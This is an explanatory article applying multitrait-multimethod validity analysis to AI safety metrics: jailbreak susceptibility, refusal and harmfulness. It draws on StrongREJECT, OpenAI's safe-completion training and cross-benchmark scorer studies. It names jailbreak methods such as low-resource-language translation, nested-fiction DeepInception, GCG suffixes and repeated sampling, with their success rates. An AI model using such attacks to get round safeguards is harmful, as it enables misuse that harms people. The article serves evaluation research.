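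A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. The classic case was a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness. These correlations are no evidence that social intelligence is a separate trait.

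To find a better example, Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed ratings of 124 first-year students of clinical psychology on 22 traits. The students had rated themselves and their teammates, and the assessment staff had also rated the students. For 13 of the 22 traits, the same-trait correlations clearly exceeded the different-trait correlations for every pair of methods. Assertiveness did best overall, correlating 0.71 between staff and teammates, 0.48 between staff and self, and 0.46 between teammates and self. However, the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, so part of the 0.71 may reflect copying. Campbell and Fiske therefore put most weight on the agreement between teammates and self.

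They suggested considering three explanations when two methods fail to agree at all: both methods may be inadequate, one may measure a different trait, or the supposed trait may be a set of separate habits that different tests bring out. A safety team whose phrase list and judge model disagree about harmfulness would face the same three possibilities.

### The trait-method equation

A simple equation explains where the numbers in the matrix come from:

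x = λT + γM + e

Here x is a language model's score for one trait by one method, T is the model's true level of the trait, and e is random error. M is the model's level of whatever else affects scores from that method, regardless of the trait. If the method is a phrase list, for example, M could be the model's tendency to use stock apologies. The variables x, T and M are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and T, M and e are assumed to be uncorrelated. Then λ is the correlation between x and T, γ is the correlation between x and M, and e has variance 1 − λ² − γ². M matters only if it varies between language models, because adding the same amount to every model's score doesn't change correlations.

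Let any two traits correlate φ, and assume for now that the methods are unrelated to one another. Multiplying two scores and averaging gives their expected correlation. All the products of unrelated terms average to zero, which leaves:

- λ² for the same trait by different methods
- λ²φ + γ² for different traits by the same method
- λ²φ for different traits by different methods
- λ² + γ² for the same trait by the same method on a rerun, which is the reliability.

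In this invented matrix, each score has a trait loading of λ = 0.7 and a method loading of γ = 0.3, and different traits correlate at φ = 0.3. Scores for the same trait from different methods then correlate at λ² = 0.49, and scores for different traits from the same method correlate at λ²φ + γ² = 0.147 + 0.09 ≈ 0.24.

If γ rises to 0.6, the methods affect the scores much more. The same-trait correlation stays at 0.49, so an evaluator who checked only whether the phrase list and the judge agree would notice no change. But scores for different traits from the same method now correlate at 0.147 + 0.36 = 0.51, so the matrix fails the third criterion. Reliability rises from 0.58 to 0.85 because a rerun repeats the method's bias, but the scores track the trait no better than before.

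The matrix fails this comparison whenever γ² is greater than λ²(1 − φ). With λ = 0.7, that happens once γ passes 0.59 if the trait correlation φ is 0.3, and once γ passes 0.31 if φ is 0.8. Closely related traits therefore make the criterion much harder to meet, so a failure alone does not prove that the methods are bad. Campbell and Fiske advised including at least two traits that theory expects to be independent. This matters for safety metrics because a model that is easy to jailbreak will probably also refuse less and give more harmful replies.

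In *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models*, Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2015) give the general version, in which each score has its own λ and γ. The λ² in the formulas above becomes the product of two different λs, and γ² the product of two γs. They applied their framework to German survey answers and government records about people's jobs and income. Both sources contain errors, which the crossed design allows for. Their framework also covers yes-or-no scores, for which the equation becomes a form of item response model (a model of how likely a given test-taker is to pass a given item).

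### When the methods share an artifact

So far the method factors have been uncorrelated. Suppose instead that an apologetic tone affects scores from both the phrase list and the judge model, so that their method factors have a correlation of ψ. The expected correlation between any two scores from different methods then rises by ψγ². It becomes λ² + ψγ² when the scores measure the same trait and λ²φ + ψγ² when they measure different traits.

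Let ψ = 0.8, and let the scores depend more on the artifact than on the trait, with λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.7. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones; φ = 0.3 in all three.

| Invented case | Rerun of the same score | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method | Different traits, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak method effects (λ = 0.7, γ = 0.3, ψ = 0) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
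| Strong method effects (λ = 0.7, γ = 0.6, ψ = 0) | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Shared artifact (λ = 0.4, γ = 0.7, ψ = 0.8) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The shared-artifact case has the highest same-trait agreement of the three, 0.55, even though its scores track the traits least well. Only 0.16 of that agreement comes from the trait, and the other 0.39 comes from the artifact. The matrix still meets all four criteria, though barely, because 0.55 is higher than both 0.54 and 0.44. An evaluator who treated the criteria as a checklist would accept these metrics.

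The 0.44 is a warning sign because it is high for scores that are supposed to share neither a trait nor a method. Campbell and Fiske saw that overlapping methods raise every correlation between them, including those on the validity diagonal. They concluded that researchers can usually hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning how far the same-trait values rise above the different-trait values around them. In the equation, the artifact cancels out of this difference, leaving λ²(1 − φ). The difference is 0.34 in both cases with unrelated methods and 0.11 in the shared-artifact case, so it ranks the metrics correctly, whereas raw agreement does not.

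A similar subtraction is less helpful for estimating method effects. Campbell and Fiske judged the size of a method effect by how much more strongly different traits correlate when measured by the same method than by different methods. In the equation, that difference is γ²(1 − ψ), which excludes any variance the methods share. In the shared-artifact case it is only 0.10, although the method accounts for 0.49 of the variance in each score.

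The 0.44 could also come from good measures of closely related traits. Suppose the method effects of the phrase list and the judge model are uncorrelated (ψ = 0), both measures are good (λ = 0.743, γ = 0.313), and the three traits are closely related (φ = 0.797). The equation then gives 0.65, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.44, the same numbers as before. No analysis of this matrix can therefore distinguish this case from the earlier one, in which the measures are poor and the three traits are fairly distinct.

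Campbell and Fiske found the same ambiguity in data that H. S. Conrad had collected by testing knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts with verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61 percent of the systematic variance, the form of the questions for just over 21 percent, and their content for just over 11 percent. In the published data, scores that shared neither content nor form correlated 0.47 on average. Sharing a form added about 0.17, and sharing content added 0.09. Dividing these numbers by the average reliability of 0.77 roughly reproduces Vernon's percentages.

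The general factor might have been real competence, for instance from experience in industrial workshops. It might also have come from things both forms of the test shared, such as multiple-choice answers, machine-readable answer sheets, or some people's greater test-taking skill and motivation. Campbell and Fiske called it "uninterpretable" until someone added more diverse methods and more independent traits. They noted that the 21 percent was a minimum for the effect of test form, because it left out everything the verbal and pictorial questions had in common.

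### Why one method must be free of the artifact

Adding a method that does not share the artifact resolves the ambiguity. Suppose specialists rate the same three traits by checking whether the instructions in a reply would work, and their ratings correlate 0.6 with each trait. This works even if the specialists have their own biases, as long as those biases are unrelated to the artifact that affects the phrase list and the judge model.

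If the artifact explains the 0.44, the specialists' ratings should correlate 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with the phrase list for the same trait and 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.07 for a different trait. If the traits are closely related, the correlations should be 0.45 and 0.36. The evaluator does not need to know how good the specialists are, because dividing the different-trait correlation by the same-trait correlation cancels both methods' λs and leaves φ, which is 0.3 under the first explanation and 0.8 under the second. Substituting φ into the earlier difference, λ²(1 − φ) = 0.112, then gives λ² for the phrase list and the judge, which is 0.16 if φ is 0.3.

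Adding more methods that share the artifact would not remove it, just as adding judges does not remove an error they all make. Campbell and Fiske recommended using methods for which there is "no prior reason for believing that they share method variance". Where that can't be done, they advised varying the data sources, setting, observers' roles and scoring procedure as much as possible.

Two clearly different methods are enough to show convergence, but the matrix can show that a metric is distinct only from the traits it includes. If the evaluator leaves out general capability, a harmfulness score that differs from refusal and jailbreak susceptibility might still measure capability.

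### Criticism of the 1959 criteria

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main objections to Campbell and Fiske's original criteria. The criteria compare observed correlations, which mix the traits' real relationships with measurement error. Campbell and Fiske also offered no formal significance tests for the matrix as a whole and left the boundary between traits and methods unclear.

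Measurement error in one metric can make another, good metric fail. In the case with weak method effects, the phrase list has λ = 0.7. If the judge model is so noisy that its λ is only 0.3, same-trait agreement between the two is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, lower than the 0.24 between different traits scored by the phrase list. The phrase list now fails the third criterion, although only the judge has changed. Campbell and Fiske warned that one unreliable test could make another appear to have method effects, but their criteria did not correct for this.

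The boundary between trait and method depends on what the researcher wants to know. An apologetic tone is an artifact when measuring harmfulness, but it becomes a trait if the researcher is studying how politely models refuse. Campbell and Fiske accepted this and showed that the social intelligence data could be rearranged so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary were the traits and the social or abstract content was the method.

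Marsh and colleagues show that this choice can determine whether a matrix passes. They analyzed data from 18,047 eighth-grade students on five attributes, such as self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject) and achievement, in each of five school subjects. Self-concept in mathematics correlated 0.51 with self-concept in physics and 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The third criterion is therefore met by a margin of 0.16 if self-concept is treated as the trait and the school subject as the method, but missed by the same margin if the two roles are swapped.

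Another assumption is that trait and method effects add together. That would be wrong if, for example, phrase matching worked well for refusal and badly for harmfulness. In the student data, about a third of the variance came from particular combinations of attribute and subject, and the most common statistical models of the matrix cannot represent them.

### Confirmatory factor models

Most later researchers replaced the comparison by eye with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which trait and which method each score depends on, and software then estimates the values of λ, γ and the factor correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix. In the standard correlated-trait, correlated-method model, traits can correlate with each other, and so can methods, but traits cannot correlate with methods.

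Three traits and three methods give nine scores, which have 45 variances and covariances. The model has 33 unknowns: 18 loadings (the λs and γs), nine error variances, three correlations between traits and three between methods. There are 12 more variances and covariances than unknowns, so the data seem to be enough to estimate the model and test it.

The model often fails in practice. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* (Eid, 2000) noted that it has no unique solution if all the scores that depend on the same factor depend on it equally strongly. The shared-artifact matrix is an example, since two quite different sets of values fit it perfectly. Adding a third method with the same shared artifact would not solve the problem. With real data, the software may fail to find a solution or report impossible results, such as a negative variance.

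In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (1989), Marsh analyzed three studies and often got impossible estimates, such as negative variances. Technical fixes that prevented negative variances tended to hide the problem without solving it. More seriously, the supposed method factors sometimes contained trait variance. When he added outside criteria of validity to the models, their correlations with the method factors supported this interpretation. An evaluator who used such a model to subtract "method variance" could therefore remove part of the trait.

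Marsh recommended the correlated-uniqueness model, which drops the method factors and lets the error terms of all scores from the same method correlate freely. It usually gives a proper solution, but it assumes that different methods are unrelated, an assumption that an evaluator worried about a shared artifact cannot make. Applied to the shared-artifact matrix, it would fit perfectly but overestimate how closely the metrics track their traits, giving 0.74 when the true figure is 0.4.

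### Choosing a reference method

Eid proposed a different solution, known as CT-C(M−1) because it has one method factor fewer than there are methods. The researcher chooses one method as the reference, and the model works in three steps:

1. It separates each score into a true score, which would recur on a rerun, and random error.
2. It predicts the true score from every other method using the reference method's true score for the same trait.
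3. It treats whatever the reference cannot predict as the other method's specific effect.

A method's consistency is the share of its reliable variance that the reference predicts, and its method specificity is the rest. Method effects are what remains after this prediction, so they are uncorrelated by construction with the reference scores for the same trait. The model also has a unique solution in some conditions where the standard model does not.

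The drawback is that the "trait" now means whatever the reference method measures, including its systematic errors. In the shared-artifact case, suppose the evaluator uses the phrase list as the reference for the judge model. The two methods' true scores correlate 0.552/0.65 = 0.85, so the judge's consistency is 0.85², or 0.72. If the reference were specialist ratings with no systematic error, the consistency would be 0.16/0.65 = 0.25, which is the judge's actual share of trait variance. The contaminated reference makes the same judge look nearly three times as valid. An evaluator should choose the method with the best independent case for being free of the artifact, even if it is noisier, because the statistical model allows for random error.

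The model suits methods that differ in kind. *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* used it for this reason, since mothers, fathers and teachers rated the same children and each saw different parts of their behavior. Interchangeable raters, such as several students who rate one teacher, need a different model. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, suggest that some common estimation failures arise because researchers use a model that does not match their design. Several judge models drawn from a large pool might count as interchangeable, but a phrase list, a judge model and a chemist would not.

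### Sample size

Marsh and colleagues say that experts disagree on which factor model is best, and they propose a compromise that keeps the 1959 comparisons but applies them to correlations corrected for measurement error. The researcher measures each combination of trait and method with several indicators, which for a safety metric could be separate batches of prompts. The researcher then estimates the corrected correlations using a factor model with no method factors, and tests whether the same-trait correlations are significantly higher than the others. In the student data, the same-trait correlations averaged 0.43. They exceeded the correlations that shared neither attribute nor subject by 0.28, and those that shared only the subject by 0.04.

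This approach avoids most of the estimation failures, but like Spearman's correction it does not remove an artifact that all the methods share.

It also needs a lot of data. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three indicators for each combination and more than 200 cases, though they stress that no minimum applies to every study. In a study of safety metrics, each case is usually one language model. With 200 models, a correlation of 0.49 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the gap between 0.49 and 0.24 in the first invented matrix would be fairly clear. With 20 models, the standard error is about 0.17, and the gap of 0.25 would have a standard error of nearly 0.3 if the two estimates were independent. With so few models, a sound set of metrics could easily fail the criteria, or a poor set could pass.

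## Defining jailbreak success, refusal and harmfulness separately

To use a multitrait-multimethod design, researchers need to define the traits before correlating them. Safety evaluators often skip this step. If jailbreak success, refusal and harmfulness are three names for one measurement, their correlations follow from the definitions and are not evidence about the models.

Four attributes need separate definitions:

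- Harmful intent belongs to a request. It is a harmful purpose that the user states or strongly implies.
- Refusal belongs to a reply. A reply is a refusal if it declines to do what the user asked.
- Useful harmful content also belongs to a reply. It is information or text that would materially help someone cause harm.
- Susceptibility to attack belongs to a model. It is how much more often the model gives useful harmful content when an attacker reworks a request than when someone makes the same request plainly, with the same number of attempts.

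### Replies that separate the traits

Two requests for the same information can imply very different intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two questions for o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. Both asked for the same electrical specifications for igniting a firework composition from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". GPT-5, which had different safety training, withheld the specifications even when the question sounded innocent, but pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

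A reply can also be unhelpful without being a refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back into English. They read 50 replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only repeated the request in English, as if the user had wanted a translation.

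| Reply | Declines? | Useful harmful content? | Useful to an honest user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 refuses the second firework question | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5 withholds the specifications and suggests safe steps | Yes | No | Yes |
| The invented reply about cameras declines to help with spying, then explains some weaknesses | Yes | Some | Some |
| Vicuna translates the harmful request back into English | No | No | No |
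| o3 answers the first firework question in full | No | Yes | Yes |

Phrase matching would probably put the first three replies in one group and the last two in another. A scorer that looks for harmful content would put Vicuna's translation with the first two replies.

Safe partial answers are harder to place. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) calls them "safe partial compliance". Its example is a reply that says a question about concerts raises serious safety concerns and then recommends emergency planning and contacting the venue's staff. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. It notes that the line between refusal and safe compliance depends on the judge, and it merges the two for most of its metrics.

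Evaluators can reach different conclusions depending on how they count partial refusals. *UpSafe°C* (2025) uses harmless requests that look harmful to compare a new safety method with ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model fully refused 39.9 percent of the requests and partly refused 1.0 percent, while the new method fully refused 30.1 percent and partly refused 9.7 percent. The new method therefore refuses about ten percentage points less often if partial refusals count as answers, but only about one point less often if they count as refusals. The median partial refusal was 2,227 characters long, compared with 48 for a full refusal, so many partial refusals could contain a substantial answer.

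A refusal may also have nothing to do with safety. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, separates safety refusals from replies that decline for lack of information. Because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be wrong, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of "useful compliance", which counts an answer to a harmless request only if it is helpful and correct.

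### Correlations that follow from the definitions

Suppose an evaluator counts an attack as successful whenever the reply is not a refusal. Each reply's success score is then 1 minus its refusal score, so the two scores correlate at exactly −1 however the models behave. If the evaluator reverses the refusal score so that higher means less safe, the correlation becomes +1, which looks like perfect convergent validity. Using different prompts for the two scores would make the correlation less than perfect, but both would still measure refusal.

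A weaker dependence arises when one score is part of another. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, defines a non-harmful rate as the share of prompts that a model either refuses or answers safely. If the refusal rate and the safe-answer rate varied equally across models and were uncorrelated, the non-harmful rate would still correlate 0.71 (1/√2) with the refusal rate. *UniSAFE* avoids confusion by also reporting the two parts separately. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of its non-harmful results were refusals.

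StrongREJECT has a less obvious dependence of this kind. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it to handle attacks that stop a model from refusing but obtain nothing useful. An earlier paper had reported a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full replies contained no actionable information about explosives.

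Their judge model decides whether the reply refuses (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, the formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

In terms of the original ratings s and c, this equals (1 − refused) × (s + c − 2)/8. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 3/8, or about 0.38, which is roughly what the camera reply might get.

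The formula handles empty jailbreaks well. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average relative to human raters, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. But the first factor makes refusal part of the harmfulness score. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests, and its answers to the rest have an average quality of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Refusal and the StrongREJECT score then correlate at −0.90 across the replies. If several models refuse at different rates but give equally good answers when they don't refuse, their refusal rates and average scores correlate at −1.

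Multiplying the factors makes sense for estimating how much an attacker gains, because a model has to be both willing and able to help. It is less suited to studying willingness and ability themselves, because they can move in opposite directions. Souly and colleagues showed this by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, so that any change in its scores would reflect ability. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers in both tests. A low StrongREJECT score could therefore mean that the model was cautious or that the attack had impaired its ability to answer.

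### Safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety training, which weakened the link between refusal and safety. It had trained earlier models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. It trained GPT-5 to give a direct answer, a high-level "safe-completion" that leaves out operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives.

During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A detailed answer that seriously violates policy gets no reward because s is 0. A safe reply can get a high reward either by answering the question or by offering constructive alternatives. If two refusals are both completely safe, but a bare one has a helpfulness of 0.1 and one with good alternatives has 0.6, the second gets six times the reward.

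Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They classified intent from the prompt alone and graded safety from the reply. They also rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal getting a 1. GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with legitimate and harmful uses) and by 10 on malicious ones. It was also more helpful. But GPT-5 is a stronger model than o3, so a comparison of two smaller models that differed only in safety training is more informative about the training method. In that comparison, the model trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over one point on the four-point scale,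 because it gave fewer bare refusals.

An evaluator who measured safety by counting bare refusals would have missed the improvement or mistaken it for a decline. Phrase matching would count GPT-5's reply about fireworks as a refusal because it opens with "Sorry", but it would count an equally safe general answer without an apology as a successful attack.

The share of replies that are unsafe doesn't measure how harmful those replies are. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

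OpenAI's published metrics have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports "not_unsafe", the share of replies that do not violate policy. It uses the same metric for a jailbreak test called StrongReject, but OpenAI's own policy graders score the replies, so the results are not comparable with scores from the StrongREJECT formula. OpenAI kept "not_unsafe" as the primary metric for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the main metric "safe completion rate" and assesses over-refusal separately. For jailbreaks, however, it reports how often the model refused to give unsafe assistance under a fixed set of attacks. For attacks that adapt over several turns, it reports whether replies could meaningfully facilitate harm. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 5 also separates harmless replies to harmful requests from over-refusal of benign ones.

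Researchers outside OpenAI have handled safe completions in different ways. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that take images and text, excludes safe completions from its corrected refusal rate. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between refusing and complying but steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives. Refusal rates from these projects may therefore mean different things.

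### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate counts the goals an attacker achieves, so it can rise simply because the attacker gets more attempts at each one. The test represents each goal with a plain "base prompt", such as a request for help with a phishing website.

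Their definition of what the rate should estimate starts with a threat model, which consists of a criterion s for which replies count as undesirable, a distribution D of goals, and conditions C, such as the attacker's resources and access to the model. Evaluators must also state how they combine several attempts at one goal. In practice, a judge J stands in for s, and a list of base prompts stands in for D. Comparing two rates is meaningful if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge and prompts measure those quantities accurately.

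Published comparisons can fail the first condition. One paper reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, which only varies the sampling settings, and 0.31 for GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt. But GCG had one reply per goal, while Generation Exploitation had 392 (eight at each of 49 settings) and submitted the one that a scoring model rated highest. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 percent.

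Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with more samples. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success rate of single replies stayed near 0.2 at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, which controls how random replies are. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many prompts but raised it slightly above zero for others, and a small chance is enough when the attacker gets many tries. On another set of prompts, sampling 50 replies to each unmodified prompt gave a success rate of 0.83 for Llama 2 7B Chat. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 0.88 on this model, with a different judge.

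The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Suppose Model A has a 2 percent chance of giving a harmful reply each time it receives any request, while Model B always complies with one-fifth of the requests and never with the others. With one attempt per request, A scores 2 percent and B scores 20 percent. With 392 attempts per request, A scores over 99.9 percent and B still scores 20 percent.

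Base prompts can undermine a comparison too. The 160 supposedly harmful prompts in the same earlier comparison included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would be a clear violation for one, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Many asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign scripts. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. A model that refuses only what policy forbids would look unsafe on prompts like these.

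Judge errors can make equally safe models look different. Let α be the true success rate for single attempts, TPR the share of true successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected attack success rate is then

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the paper's example, two systems both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. But it makes more false negatives than false positives on System A, and the reverse on System B. For System A, TPR is 0.76 and FPR is 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. For System B, they are 0.90 and 0.30, so the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. System B looks considerably less safe, even though the systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

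If an evaluator knows both error rates for each system, solving the equation for α gives (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which recovers 0.5 in both cases. Estimating those rates requires reliably labeled replies from each system, but jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each target model. That accuracy can vary widely between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent.

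In the trait-method equation, the 0.14 gap between Systems A and B is method variance. If the judge's errors come from System B's general writing style, they will probably also affect its refusal and harmfulness scores, and make the three traits seem more closely related than they are.

### The same attacks under different scorers

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of scorer matters for whole groups of attacks. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each pairing of attack and model. They scored the results with keyword matching, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3 following StrongREJECT's instructions.

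The translation attack succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases under keyword matching, 62.7 percent under the classifier and 2.7 percent under Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two scorers and last under the third. DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fiction, scored 0 percent under the classifier but 37.3 percent under Qwen3, so the classifier was not simply more lenient than Qwen3. Changing the classifier's threshold alone would not make both results match Qwen3's.

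An attack that uses persuasive rewording succeeded against Vicuna on 92 percent of requests when scored by keyword matching and 100 percent when scored by Qwen3. So for at least four requests, every reply contained a listed refusal phrase, but Qwen3 scored at least one reply to each as specific and convincing.

Rankings also changed with the number and arrangement of attempts. In one setup, DeepInception scored 32 percent on Vicuna with one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64 percent with up to 25 replies. In a second setup, which allowed each attack up to five replies, DeepInception scored 66 percent and the rewriting attack scored 16 percent. The second setup also gave the rewriting attack one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

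In another test, the team sent Llama 2 the original requests without any attack. With one reply per request, none of the three scorers recorded a success. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100 percent under keyword matching, 80 percent under the classifier and 50 percent under Qwen3. One researcher, reading the replies informally, put the rate at about 42 percent. False positives accumulate quickly over this many replies. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a completely safe model would appear to fail on 87 percent of requests after 100 tries.

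Nguyen and colleagues did not validate their version of the Qwen3 scorer or repeat the full experiment, so the smaller differences may be noise. The 93-point gap is too large to be noise, and the translated requests that Vicuna returned explain at least part of it.

### A design with separate traits

No published study appears to have measured jailbreak susceptibility, refusal and harmful content with the same set of methods. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) comes fairly close. It scores compliance with harmless requests using a keyword filter, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but safety using Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool. Because no scorer covers both traits, the study cannot show how much of the correlation between them comes from sharing a method.

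A fully crossed study could look like this:

| Trait and its prompts | Word lists | Judge model | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: plain harmful requests | Share of replies with a listed refusal phrase | Share that decline under a written definition | Share that decline under the same definition |
| Susceptibility: other harmful requests, each made plainly and under attack | Increase in replies that contain listed key facts | Increase in replies with usable harmful detail | Increase in replies whose instructions would work |
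| Harmful content: dual-use questions that nearly all the models answer | Average number of listed key facts | Average rating of harmful detail | Average rating of how much the reply would help someone cause harm |

None of these scores counts a refusal as proof that an attack failed, and the last row measures harmful content without a refusal factor. The evaluator should first have experts remove requests that would break no policy, then assign the remaining harmful requests at random to the first two rows. Without random assignment, one set might be easier or cover different topics. Using separate prompts means one badly worded request cannot distort the scores for two traits.

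The evaluator should use the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings for requests with and without the attack. Susceptibility should be reported separately for models that answer most plain harmful requests, since an attack can't raise their answer rate much. Accuracy on simple factual questions could serve as the nearly unrelated trait that Campbell and Fiske advised including.

The specialists cost the most. Suppose they rate one reply to each of 50 prompts for refusal, another 50 replies for harmful content, and 50 pairs of replies for susceptibility. They would rate 200 replies per model, or 40,000 for 200 models. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 replies, about $1.84 per reply. At that price, 40,000 replies would cost about $73,000, and chemists or security experts would charge much more than ordinary labelers. An evaluator could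 save money by having specialists rate fewer replies per model, but the scores would be less reliable. Without any specialists, the evaluator would have only the word lists and the judge model, and could not tell whether those two share an artifact.

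## A crossed test of prompts and scorers in five harm benchmarks

Two safety benchmarks can give different results for the same model because their prompts differ or because their scorers grade replies differently. Their ordinary results can't show which, because each benchmark uses its own prompts and scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the prompts from the scorers in five benchmarks and tested every combination. The five were StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions, both mentioned above, and HarmEval, HEx-PHI and JailbreakBench. All five draw their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI providers, so one might expect them to measure much the same thing.

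The team tested 13 open models. Four were widely used chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen). Three were "abliterated" variants, whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse, and six were popular fine-tuned models, some specialized in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same reply, so chance variation in the replies cannot explain a difference between two scorers on one prompt set. The team converted all grades to safe or unsafe, counting 4 or 5 on HEx-PHI's five-point scale as unsafe, and compared the 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

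| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Average on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 0.211 | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.568 | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Compliance that violates policy | 2.508 (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.29 |
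| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | 0.12 |

In the last column, the share of the same replies counted as unsafe ranges from 12 to 97 percent, depending on the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates near 100 percent on the other prompt sets. Because its rates barely differed between models, Khan and Hadfield-Menell dropped it from comparisons that depend on such differences and kept only the benchmark's prompts.

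The benchmarks' own averages are a poor guide to how readily their scorers call a reply unsafe. StrongREJECT's average is much lower than HarmEval's (0.211 against 0.568), but StrongREJECT's scorer flagged more of the ForbiddenQuestions replies than HarmEval's did.

### Swapping scorers and swapping prompts

To compare the two sources of disagreement, the team held the prompts fixed and computed the standard deviation of the unsafe rate across scorers, then held the scorer fixed and did the same across prompt sets. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets.

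This evidence is weaker than it looks from the two medians. Scorer swaps caused more variation for 8 of the 13 models, and a fair coin would produce 8 or more heads in 13 tosses 29 percent of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gave a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The result also depends on which scorers are included, and a different set of five benchmarks could plausibly reverse it. The four lower rates in the table's last column have a standard deviation of 0.14, and adding the ForbiddenQuestions scorer raises it to 0.32.

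The results from JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.090 for HEx-PHI, 0.139 for HarmEval and 0.142 for StrongREJECT. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. But a scorer that flags almost no replies as unsafe, or nearly all of them, also has less room to vary.

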